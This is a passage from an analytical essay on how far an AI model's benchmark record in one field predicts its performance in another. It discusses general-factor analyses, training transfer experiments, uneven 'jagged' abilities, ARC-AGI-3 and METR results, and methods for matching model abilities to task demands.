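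Restriction of range could also produce a decline. Leading models passed 90 per cent on one benchmark after another during these years, and a benchmark on which every model does well can't correlate strongly with anything.

Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores. The ten correlations that remained averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces most of that result, because removing the general component from five equally weighted benchmarks makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

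Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs resemble the broad abilities that psychologists place below *g*.

### How a time trend produces a general factor

Most of these studies mix old models with new ones, and new models are better at nearly everything. That alone can produce a general factor.

Suppose that developers improve coding and historical knowledge by completely separate work, and that both get better every year. A model's scores are then

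coding = *t* + *a*
history = *t* + *b*

where *t* depends only on the release date, and *a* and *b* are unrelated to it and to each other. If the variance (the standard deviation squared) of *t* across the models is 4, and *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1, the correlation between coding and history is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

With five abilities like this, the first principal component would account for 84 per cent of the variance, even though being good at one does nothing for the others. Among models released on the same day, the abilities would be uncorrelated, so someone choosing between this month's models by their coding scores would learn nothing about how good they are at history.

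Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of the other benchmarks.

To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks. The remaining differences still correlated at 0.71 on average, whereas they would have been uncorrelated if release date were the only thing the benchmarks had in common. The first component's share of the variation fell only from 90 to 77 per cent. The sample was just 19 models, and because progress has not followed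 a straight line, some of the 0.71 probably still reflects the trend, but release date is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Separating size from ability

Models released in the same month still differ in size, and larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. Kearns argues that researchers who leave size out of a factor analysis will mistake it for an ability.

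He compared the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 sets of puzzles, including understanding dates, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The rank correlations between sets averaged 0.64. After he controlled for model size, the average fell to 0.48.

Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model. Unlike an ordinary factor analysis, it lets size affect the abilities themselves:

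ability = *w* × log(size) + whatever size does not explain,

where *w* is how strongly size affects that ability. The logarithm means that going from one billion parameters to ten billion helps as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. He also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because they begin near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100 per cent.

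The ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. The structured model found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Simple counting and reading from tables depended mostly on the first factor, while tasks about sarcasm and everyday causes depended mostly on the second. Tasks that required following many steps depended mostly on the third, which was strong mainly in very large models. Kearns concludes that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

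His own results don't quite support that. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size, and it split the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and accounting for size changed little. All three new factors also rise with size, so the abilities they represent are probably correlated, and a general factor could still underlie all three.

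The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence. Model size explains some of the correlation between tests, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one between human mental tests. So if a user already knows how large two models are, a record in F is about as useful for comparing them as it is for comparing people.

It is also debatable whether size should count as a distortion. Extra parameters, unlike a later release date, can themselves make a model better. If they improve every ability at once, size is a common cause of those abilities, much as temperature is a common cause of the readings on a set of thermometers.

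### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

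The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word in ordinary web text, and they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI models had one general ability or separate abilities that happened to improve together. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability determined performance in all of them. Epoch adds, though, that this training might also help in other fields.

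One test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer had prepared for, correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Epoch explains that this is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't say what would be unusual for it.

The journalist has a practical reason to care which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a model that is excellent at coding should be good at economics as well. If the contingent one is right, its coding score is mostly evidence that the developer had money and skill, and the journalist would need to know whether the developer applied them to economics too.

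### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can investigate this more directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. They studied the same question in people through chess lessons and memory training, but had to compare different children. With a model, they can compare the trained version with an exact copy that did not have the training.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples.

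In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on solutions written by a larger model. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
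| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model did better on every other test, but the gains were very uneven. Its score in medicine, which depends heavily on knowledge, rose by less than three points. Its planning score rose by more than 50, which seems too large to come from better planning alone. The original model had not been trained to answer questions, so it may have been able to solve some of the problems but failed to give a usable answer.

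The fine-tuned copy shows how misleading a record in F can be. The two trained copies scored within four points of each other in competition mathematics, so a user who saw only those results would have trusted them about equally. But one was nearly twice as good as the other at programming and far better at following instructions.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while fine-tuned ones often lost some. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

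Fine-tuning may do less damage when the examples come from the model itself. *ROSS* (2026) reports further training of a larger Qwen model on the model's own earlier answers. The paper's proposed method improved every score measured in coding and instruction-following, but less selective fine-tuning on the model's successful answers to mathematics problems gave better results in those areas.

Training on code seems to help mathematics less than training on mathematics helps code. In *ROSS*, the model trained on code lost 1.77 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.61 and 2.70 on two others. On a 30-question exam, each of these changes is less than one question. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes the same asymmetry when a model picks the best of several proposed answers. Practice at choosing between mathematics answers made the model better at choosing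 between programs, but practice with programs gave only small and unstable gains in mathematics.

The paper suggests that the feedback was worse for code. A faulty program can pass a short series of tests, and a sound one can fail because of its formatting, whereas a mathematics answer is usually right or wrong. If so, the asymmetry may be due to the difference in feedback, which would make it weak evidence of how the two abilities are related.

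An AI system can improve at mathematics without learning more mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with a separate model scoring the answers for quality, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics did not improve open-ended writing in the same way. Writing improved only when a model scored the answers for quality, and it improved more when the requests were more open-ended.

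Practice at conversation improved the model's mathematics, probably because training made it use abilities it already had. Chat requests can hardly have taught it any new mathematics. The result therefore supports the deep reading less than it first appears to. The experiments used small models that answered without long chains of reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

The largest recent experiment covered only programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 67.4 to 82.0 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and from 60.1 to 64.8 per cent on repairs to existing software. On a benchmark of projects that take hours, it completed five of 20, up from one,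 though so few successes could be luck. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit from evidence that such data is valuable.

The model seems to have learned a way of working. Before training, its failures on one benchmark were mostly near misses, and the typical failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the checks on the requested feature. In training, a program earned credit for each requirement it met, but nothing if it broke something that had worked before. In the cases the researchers read, the trained model implemented the whole specification, tested its work against that specification and protected what already worked. The historians who worked on the Battle of Lexington had a similar advantage in how they worked.

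Habits like these might be useful outside programming too. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group, in which training a model on long office tasks, none of which involved programming, raised its score on the software-repair benchmark from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. This is a more distant transfer than from one coding benchmark to another, but office work with several software tools has a lot in common with programming. Both require reading instructions closely and checking each step, so Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements could explain the gain without any general ability.

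These results probably mean that the abilities overlap a good deal and that training sometimes improves the part they share. Neither of Epoch's readings, taken strictly, fits the results. If one ability determined every score, the fine-tuning by Huan and colleagues could not have raised the mathematics score from 13 to 52 per cent while lowering the programming score. If the abilities were completely separate, reinforcement learning on mathematics would not have improved programming by 11 points.

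However, these experiments cover only the last stage of training. Each began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and most of the general factor may come from that earlier stage. A model that learns to predict the next word in physics papers, court judgments and cookery books has practised all three subjects, so it could become good at all of them even if practice in one didn't improve the others.

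## What does an AI's uneven ability do to the inference?

We would expect a physicist who scores 3 standard deviations above the adult average in physics to score 1.5 above it in economics, if the two abilities correlate at 0.5. An AI model might match the physicist's score in physics, but we can't use the same calculation to predict its score in economics, because the correlation describes how the two abilities vary together among human adults.

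Abilities correlate among people partly because people have much else in common. Nearly everyone who can prove a difficult theorem learned to count first, went to school and can usually tell when an answer is absurd, so an examiner who sees the proof takes all that for granted. A language model arrives at a proof differently, so even if its proof is just as good, it is weaker evidence of the other abilities that a human mathematician would need.

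The correlations between AI models' scores don't solve the problem, because they only show how models compare with one another. Suppose models average 2 on the human scale in physics, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that scores 3 is 2 standard deviations above the average for models. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. If models' physics and economics scores correlate that strongly, we should expect this model to be 1.46 standard deviations above the models' average in economics. How that compares with people depends on how good the average model is at economics. The table assumes that models' economics scores also have a standard deviation of 0.5.

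| Typical model's economics score, on the human scale | This model's expected score | Share of adults it would beat |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.27 | 39% |
| 0 | 0.73 | 77% |
| 2 | 2.73 | 99.7% |

The model's record in physics is the same in every row, so finding out which row is right requires testing models against people in economics.

### Open conjectures and puzzle games

Researchers call the unevenness of AI abilities jaggedness. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used "jagged intelligence" for the same unevenness in the models themselves.

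The tasks that expose this unevenness have changed since then. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. A person who can prove an open conjecture would almost certainly cope with them, so a user who assumed that abilities go together in the model as they do in people would have expected it to do well.

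The contrast is smaller than it looks. The 7.8 per cent measures how efficiently the model played, although Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, takes it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. Each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. The good player is the second best of ten people trying the game for the first time. Someone who solved every level but took 50 per cent more actions than that player on each would score only 44 per cent.

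The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used a harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The table includes the later results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

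| Model | ARC Prize's ordinary harness | Reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at the launch in March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day in September. It also reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. A novice who saw only the 62.7 would think the model was weak at unfamiliar puzzles, while one who saw only the 99.9 would think it had no such weakness. Some of what looks like a lack of ability may therefore be a lack of memory, which a user's own software may or may not supply.

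### How fast the gaps close

A list of things that AI can't do may be out of date by the time a novice reads it. Even with the ordinary harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent between March and September 2026. Scores on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose in a similar way. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treat performance on ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages. When that benchmark came out in 2025, leading systems scored under 5 per cent, while people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4 per cent.

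A model that catches up on one benchmark may not have caught up on similar tasks. Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with Opus 5's results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, and it statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that mixed its rules in an unusual way.

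Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of that kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have prepared the model for it, though the Witness scores can't show whether it did. Developers have a strong incentive to work on weaknesses that a well-known benchmark has exposed. Known gaps are therefore the most likely to close, and progress on them may be poor evidence about gaps that nobody has measured.

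### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, put this at 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They estimate that recent models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long, or about 3 hours for Mythos.

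People show a steeper drop than this one from 16 hours to 3. Their 80 per cent figure is only about a twenty-fifth of their 50 per cent one. If someone had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio would be about a third. Mineault and colleagues see the lower human ratio as a strength, because people's success falls slowly as tasks get longer. They attribute this to people noticing their mistakes and recovering.

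We can estimate this roughly by assuming that success declines along a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure over time. On tasks ten times as long as their own 50 per cent horizon, people would succeed about 21 per cent of the time and models about 3 per cent. Some of the difference may come from pooling people of very different ability, since the strongest can succeed on tasks that are too long for the rest.

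METR has since extended its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people in another task, which was to score philosophical arguments.

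Two tasks are too few to represent judgement in general, but commentators describe the same weakness in daily use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi considers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but short of wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. These are impressions from one writer and other users, not measurements. But they matter more than puzzle games to a journalist asking about a tariff, because much of that question is about which considerations to include and how much weight each deserves.

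### Why the abilities are uneven

One likely cause of this unevenness is that developers can train models most effectively where a program can check the answer. This is why reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Human intuition depends on much the same kind of feedback, so good judgement about economic policy is hard for both people and models to learn.

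The same fields are also the easiest to test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them, and that models do much worse on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. He compares different kinds of task, so his comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would do on the same task in messier conditions. But if he is right about which tasks benchmarks favour, a model's published record comes mostly from the kind of work it had the most training for.

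Mineault and colleagues propose a deeper cause. Models learn from what people write and do, but the mental processes behind that behaviour leave few traces in it. They call these missing processes "cognitive dark matter". These include common sense, reasoning about other people, lifelong learning and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking.

For example, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code to display a board with pieces that users can drag, but they most often filled it with impossible positions, such as one where Black is already in check although it is White's turn. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code, but would at least have checked that the application let people practise endgames.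 One of the systems, Claude Code, was already using chess software that could have checked the positions, but it kept trying the same approach after several failures.

That is one application, and Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to manage it. Their wider theory is hard to test because someone must first decide which tasks depend on the missing processes. ARC-AGI-3 seems a reasonable candidate, since players must explore, set their own goals and change plans when one fails. Astra's results there suggest that developers can improve at least some of these abilities without the brain recordings and studies of human thinking that Mineault and colleagues recommend.

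Another possible explanation is that a model's abilities look jagged mainly because we rank tasks by how hard they are for people. People find it hard to remember thousands of legal cases, so we can usually assume that anyone who can also understands the law. Recall is much easier for a language model. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Most adults find it easy to tidy a kitchen, but robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

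These causes probably all play some part, but they would leave gaps in different places. If training is the main cause, a novice could guess where a model is weak by asking whether a program could have marked the answers. If models lack metacognition, mistakes could appear in any subject, including mathematics, whenever a task requires noticing that something has gone wrong. If human difficulty is the wrong scale for models, success on a hard question gives no assurance of success on an easy one.

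### Uneven within a single field

Closely related tasks can also produce different results. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, to 30 versions of 19 language models. Each model had to keep producing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. The number of ideas models produced on these questions correlated at 0.76 with the number they produced on general questions, about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks correlate with each other.

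Individual models were still uneven within science. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the physics of solids and liquids but less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics. The better models also varied more from question to question, partly because a model that averages 30 ideas can fall much further below its average than one that averages three. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model judged the ideas, so nobody knows how many would work. But a strong correlation across models clearly doesn't prevent any one of them from having weak spots.

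### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans's economic model explains how a system can be good on average and still fail in places that its users can't identify. He represents possible tasks as points along a line. At some of them, scattered at random, the AI has the right answer. Everywhere else it has to interpolate, which means estimating an answer from the nearest known points on either side. The true answer wanders unpredictably between those points, so the estimate gets less reliable with distance from them. If a task is *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right,

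expected squared error = *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over the gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between them alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span they experience is

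0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the known points are scattered at random, and the gap around a user's task is then on average twice as long as the average gap.

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, the expected squared error is subtracted from that value, and doing without the AI is worth 0. The engineer's average implies that an answer is worth 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, so the AI seems worth using. In practice an answer is worth 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13, so a user who relies on the AI everywhere would do better without it. A user who could see the pylons and used the AI only on the short spans would gain an average of 0.13 per task, counting the tasks they did without it.

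If the AI had twice as many known points, the spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and relying on it everywhere would become worthwhile. But users would still spend 80 per cent of their time on the longer spans. More training shortens all the spans without making them more equal, which is how Gans explains why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve.

His model also bears on the argument from F to D. When the known points are scattered at random, the length of one gap is unrelated to the length of the next. A correct answer suggests that the task was near a known point, but users learn something from it about the tasks beyond that point only if they don't already know how densely the points lie.

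The gap between the engineer's average and the walker's exists only if a benchmark gives each region equal weight, regardless of how many tasks that region contains. A benchmark that sampled the questions people ask would give the right average but still wouldn't show where the failures are. Developers also collect more training data where they expect demand, which should leave shorter gaps around popular tasks. A journalist's question about a new tariff in an unusual industry may still be far from any popular task.

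The mathematics applies equally to human experts, who also have gaps in their knowledge, but other people can find those gaps more easily. We know from long experience what physicists tend not to know, and a physicist will often admit that a question is beyond their knowledge. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models expressed 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right. Later models may be better calibrated, but without a reliable warning a user has to find each gap by trial and error. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

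### How people guess what a model can do

Users still have to decide which tasks to give a model, usually after seeing only a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people turn what they have seen a model get right or wrong into beliefs about where else it will succeed.

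Vafa and colleagues measured this with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to affect their view of whether a model could do basic arithmetic. They did generalise between subjects that seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism. They also reacted more to mistakes than to correct answers. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. For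 random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

People also took account of difficulty. If a model answered an easy question about colours correctly, they were unlikely to change their view of whether it could answer a hard one about chemistry, but they were more likely to change it if the model got the easy question wrong. This is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who fails at something easy will probably fail at something hard. It is less reliable for an AI model, because a question that is easy for people may be hard for the model.

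The survey includes several cases where the rule misled people about Llama-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023. The model correctly worked out how much of any extra income people would spend, which made participants more confident that it could do a short sum in whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also correctly identified sympathy as Hume's basis for morality, but couldn't pick out which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games for skipping school.

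A stronger model can therefore be worse to rely on. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. The user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic, so it gets 100 right and none wrong. Because the second can do advanced calculus, the user assumes it can do basic calculus too and gives it everything, so it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The weaker model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and the stronger model is better if it does less.

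Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them on 500 random pairs of questions. They used their small language model to estimate what people would believe, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' answers. The table gives the scores for three of the eight models. Each column heading is the minimum confidence users need before they rely on a model, and higher scores are better.

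| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 was the best for users who needed 50 or 90 per cent confidence, but the worst for those who needed 99 per cent. Alpaca, one of the smallest, was the best at that level. At 99 per cent, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much confidence people would have had in the wrong answers. That confidence is slightly over 60 per cent for every model, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca.

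With 500 pairs, chance could produce a difference that small. The study also predicts which model people would rely on from their stated beliefs after a single answer, and didn't observe anyone using a model for real work. The firmer result is that people had little idea which answers would be wrong, whichever model gave them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and users have had years to learn how such systems fail, so the ranking may not hold for current models. Gans's later work gives a theoretical reason to expect the same kind of problem in newer systems, but doesn't test how people generalise about them.

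### When the reasoning is visible

Many recent models show users some of the working they produce before an answer, or a summary of it. People in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* had only right and wrong answers to go on. Orderly working gives users something else to judge by, and it looks like the product of an expert mind. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages people to defer to AI systems on matters outside the systems' proven abilities.

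Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think, and therefore seem like something a person could ask for a judgement. To defer to it, users must also believe that it is better at the task than they are. We know that other people think, but we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate the dose of a drug. Lack and colleagues trace the belief that the system is better to machines' reputation for precision and to decades of publicity about computers outperforming experts.

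Someone who holds both beliefs may then commit what they call the fallacy of composition, inferring from a system's strong performance on a narrow task that it is competent at others. A program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may seem good at diagnosis in general, but it may fail on rarer diseases or on images from different patients. The same inference is often reasonable with people, because a doctor who reads scans well has usually had broad medical training. The inference is a fallacy only to the extent that the system's abilities are uncorrelated, and among AI models they are correlated to some degree.

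The reasoning a model displays may not show how it reached its answer. Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which the two didn't match, and note that users often see only a summary by a smaller model. Even accurate reasoning can be hard for a novice to use because, as Levy pointed out, a well-prepared advocate can argue as well as a genuine expert. Language models are extensively trained to produce text that reads like an expert's argument, so a model's fluent reasoning about a tariff gives a journalist weaker evidence of expertise than the same reasoning from a person would.

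Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Much of the evidence they cite concerns explanations other than visible reasoning, mostly in medicine. In one study, many participants failed to notice when two explanations of an AI system's output contradicted each other. When an explanation conflicted with established medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't".

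Another study they describe compared how members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made the public more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it. The doctors could check the explanations against what they knew about skin. A journalist who has never studied economics can't check a model's economic reasoning this way, and a physicist could check only the mathematics.

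## When does an AI's record in one domain justify relying on it in another?

A journalist who can't check a model's economic reasoning can still try to predict whether its answer will be right. The journalist can work out which abilities the question requires and look at how well the model has done on other questions that required them. The model's reputation is a worse guide, because a model can prove an open conjecture and then do badly at something people find easier.

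### Matching a model's abilities to a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method for doing this, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make. Five cover knowledge, for example of social science, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and recognising what one doesn't know, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The model was GPT-4o, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales. The collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

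Each level is defined by how many randomly chosen people you would need to be 95 per cent sure that at least one could answer the question. At level 2, that number is 10², or 100. This implies that about 26 per cent of people could answer a level 1 question, 3 per cent a level 2 question and 0.3 per cent a level 3 question.

To build a model's profile, researchers record how often it succeeds at each level of each demand. Its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning still fails half the questions at level 4. Most questions make several demands at once, so a model may fail a question at level 3 for logic because the question is also at level 5 for chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards an ability only if none of its other demands is at a higher level.

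A profile depends only on the model's own answers, so we can use it without assuming that abilities go together in the model as they do in people or across other models. This avoids the main problem with applying the physicist's formula to an AI system.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 models would get right. The table shows how well three versions did. A score of 0.8 means that if you pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, there is an 80 per cent chance that the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

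| Ratings used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusualness, amount of work and how hard the answer is to guess | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most informative ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The last column is closest to the argument from F to D, because the program's training data included nothing from the benchmark being predicted. The predictions there are useful but far from reliable. Using all the ratings instead of six helped on familiar material but not on new benchmarks, so some of what the program learned from the extra ratings probably applied only to the tests in its training data. With all the ratings, the weakest predictions on new benchmarks were for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, at only 0.67. But strong models were not harder to predict in general, since the best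 result, 0.80, was for GPT-4o.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the method's score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which Zhou and colleagues give as 0.881, not the percentage of correct predictions. The difference matters because GPT-4o got 71 per cent of the questions right, so someone who predicted success every time would have been correct that often without knowing anything about the questions.

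Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler formula that needs no trained program. For each demand, it subtracts the level the task requires from the model's ability and converts the difference *x* into a chance of success, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Suppose a question about tariffs demands level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in social science, and a model has level 5 in reasoning and level 3 in social science. Its chances are 88 per cent on reasoning and 12 per cent on social science. An ordinary average would give 50 per cent, as if good reasoning could fully make up for missing knowledge. The version that worked best in the study gives about 37 per cent, because it puts more weight on the weakest ability.

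*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same kind of profile to jobs. Experts in the work rate how important each ability is, and the method weights the model's abilities by those ratings. The result can help an employer compare models, but the method is designed without a minimum level for any ability, so a model with a good weighted score could still lack an ability the job requires.

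The description of a task may also leave out what makes it hard. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts how AI systems will do on new programming tasks, and its predictions improve when they draw on the existing code and its tests as well as the written request. The paper also finds that a system's ability is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the harness, the software that runs it. A record therefore belongs to the two together, and a newspaper that runs the same model through its own software should expect somewhat different results.

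### Questions that nobody can mark

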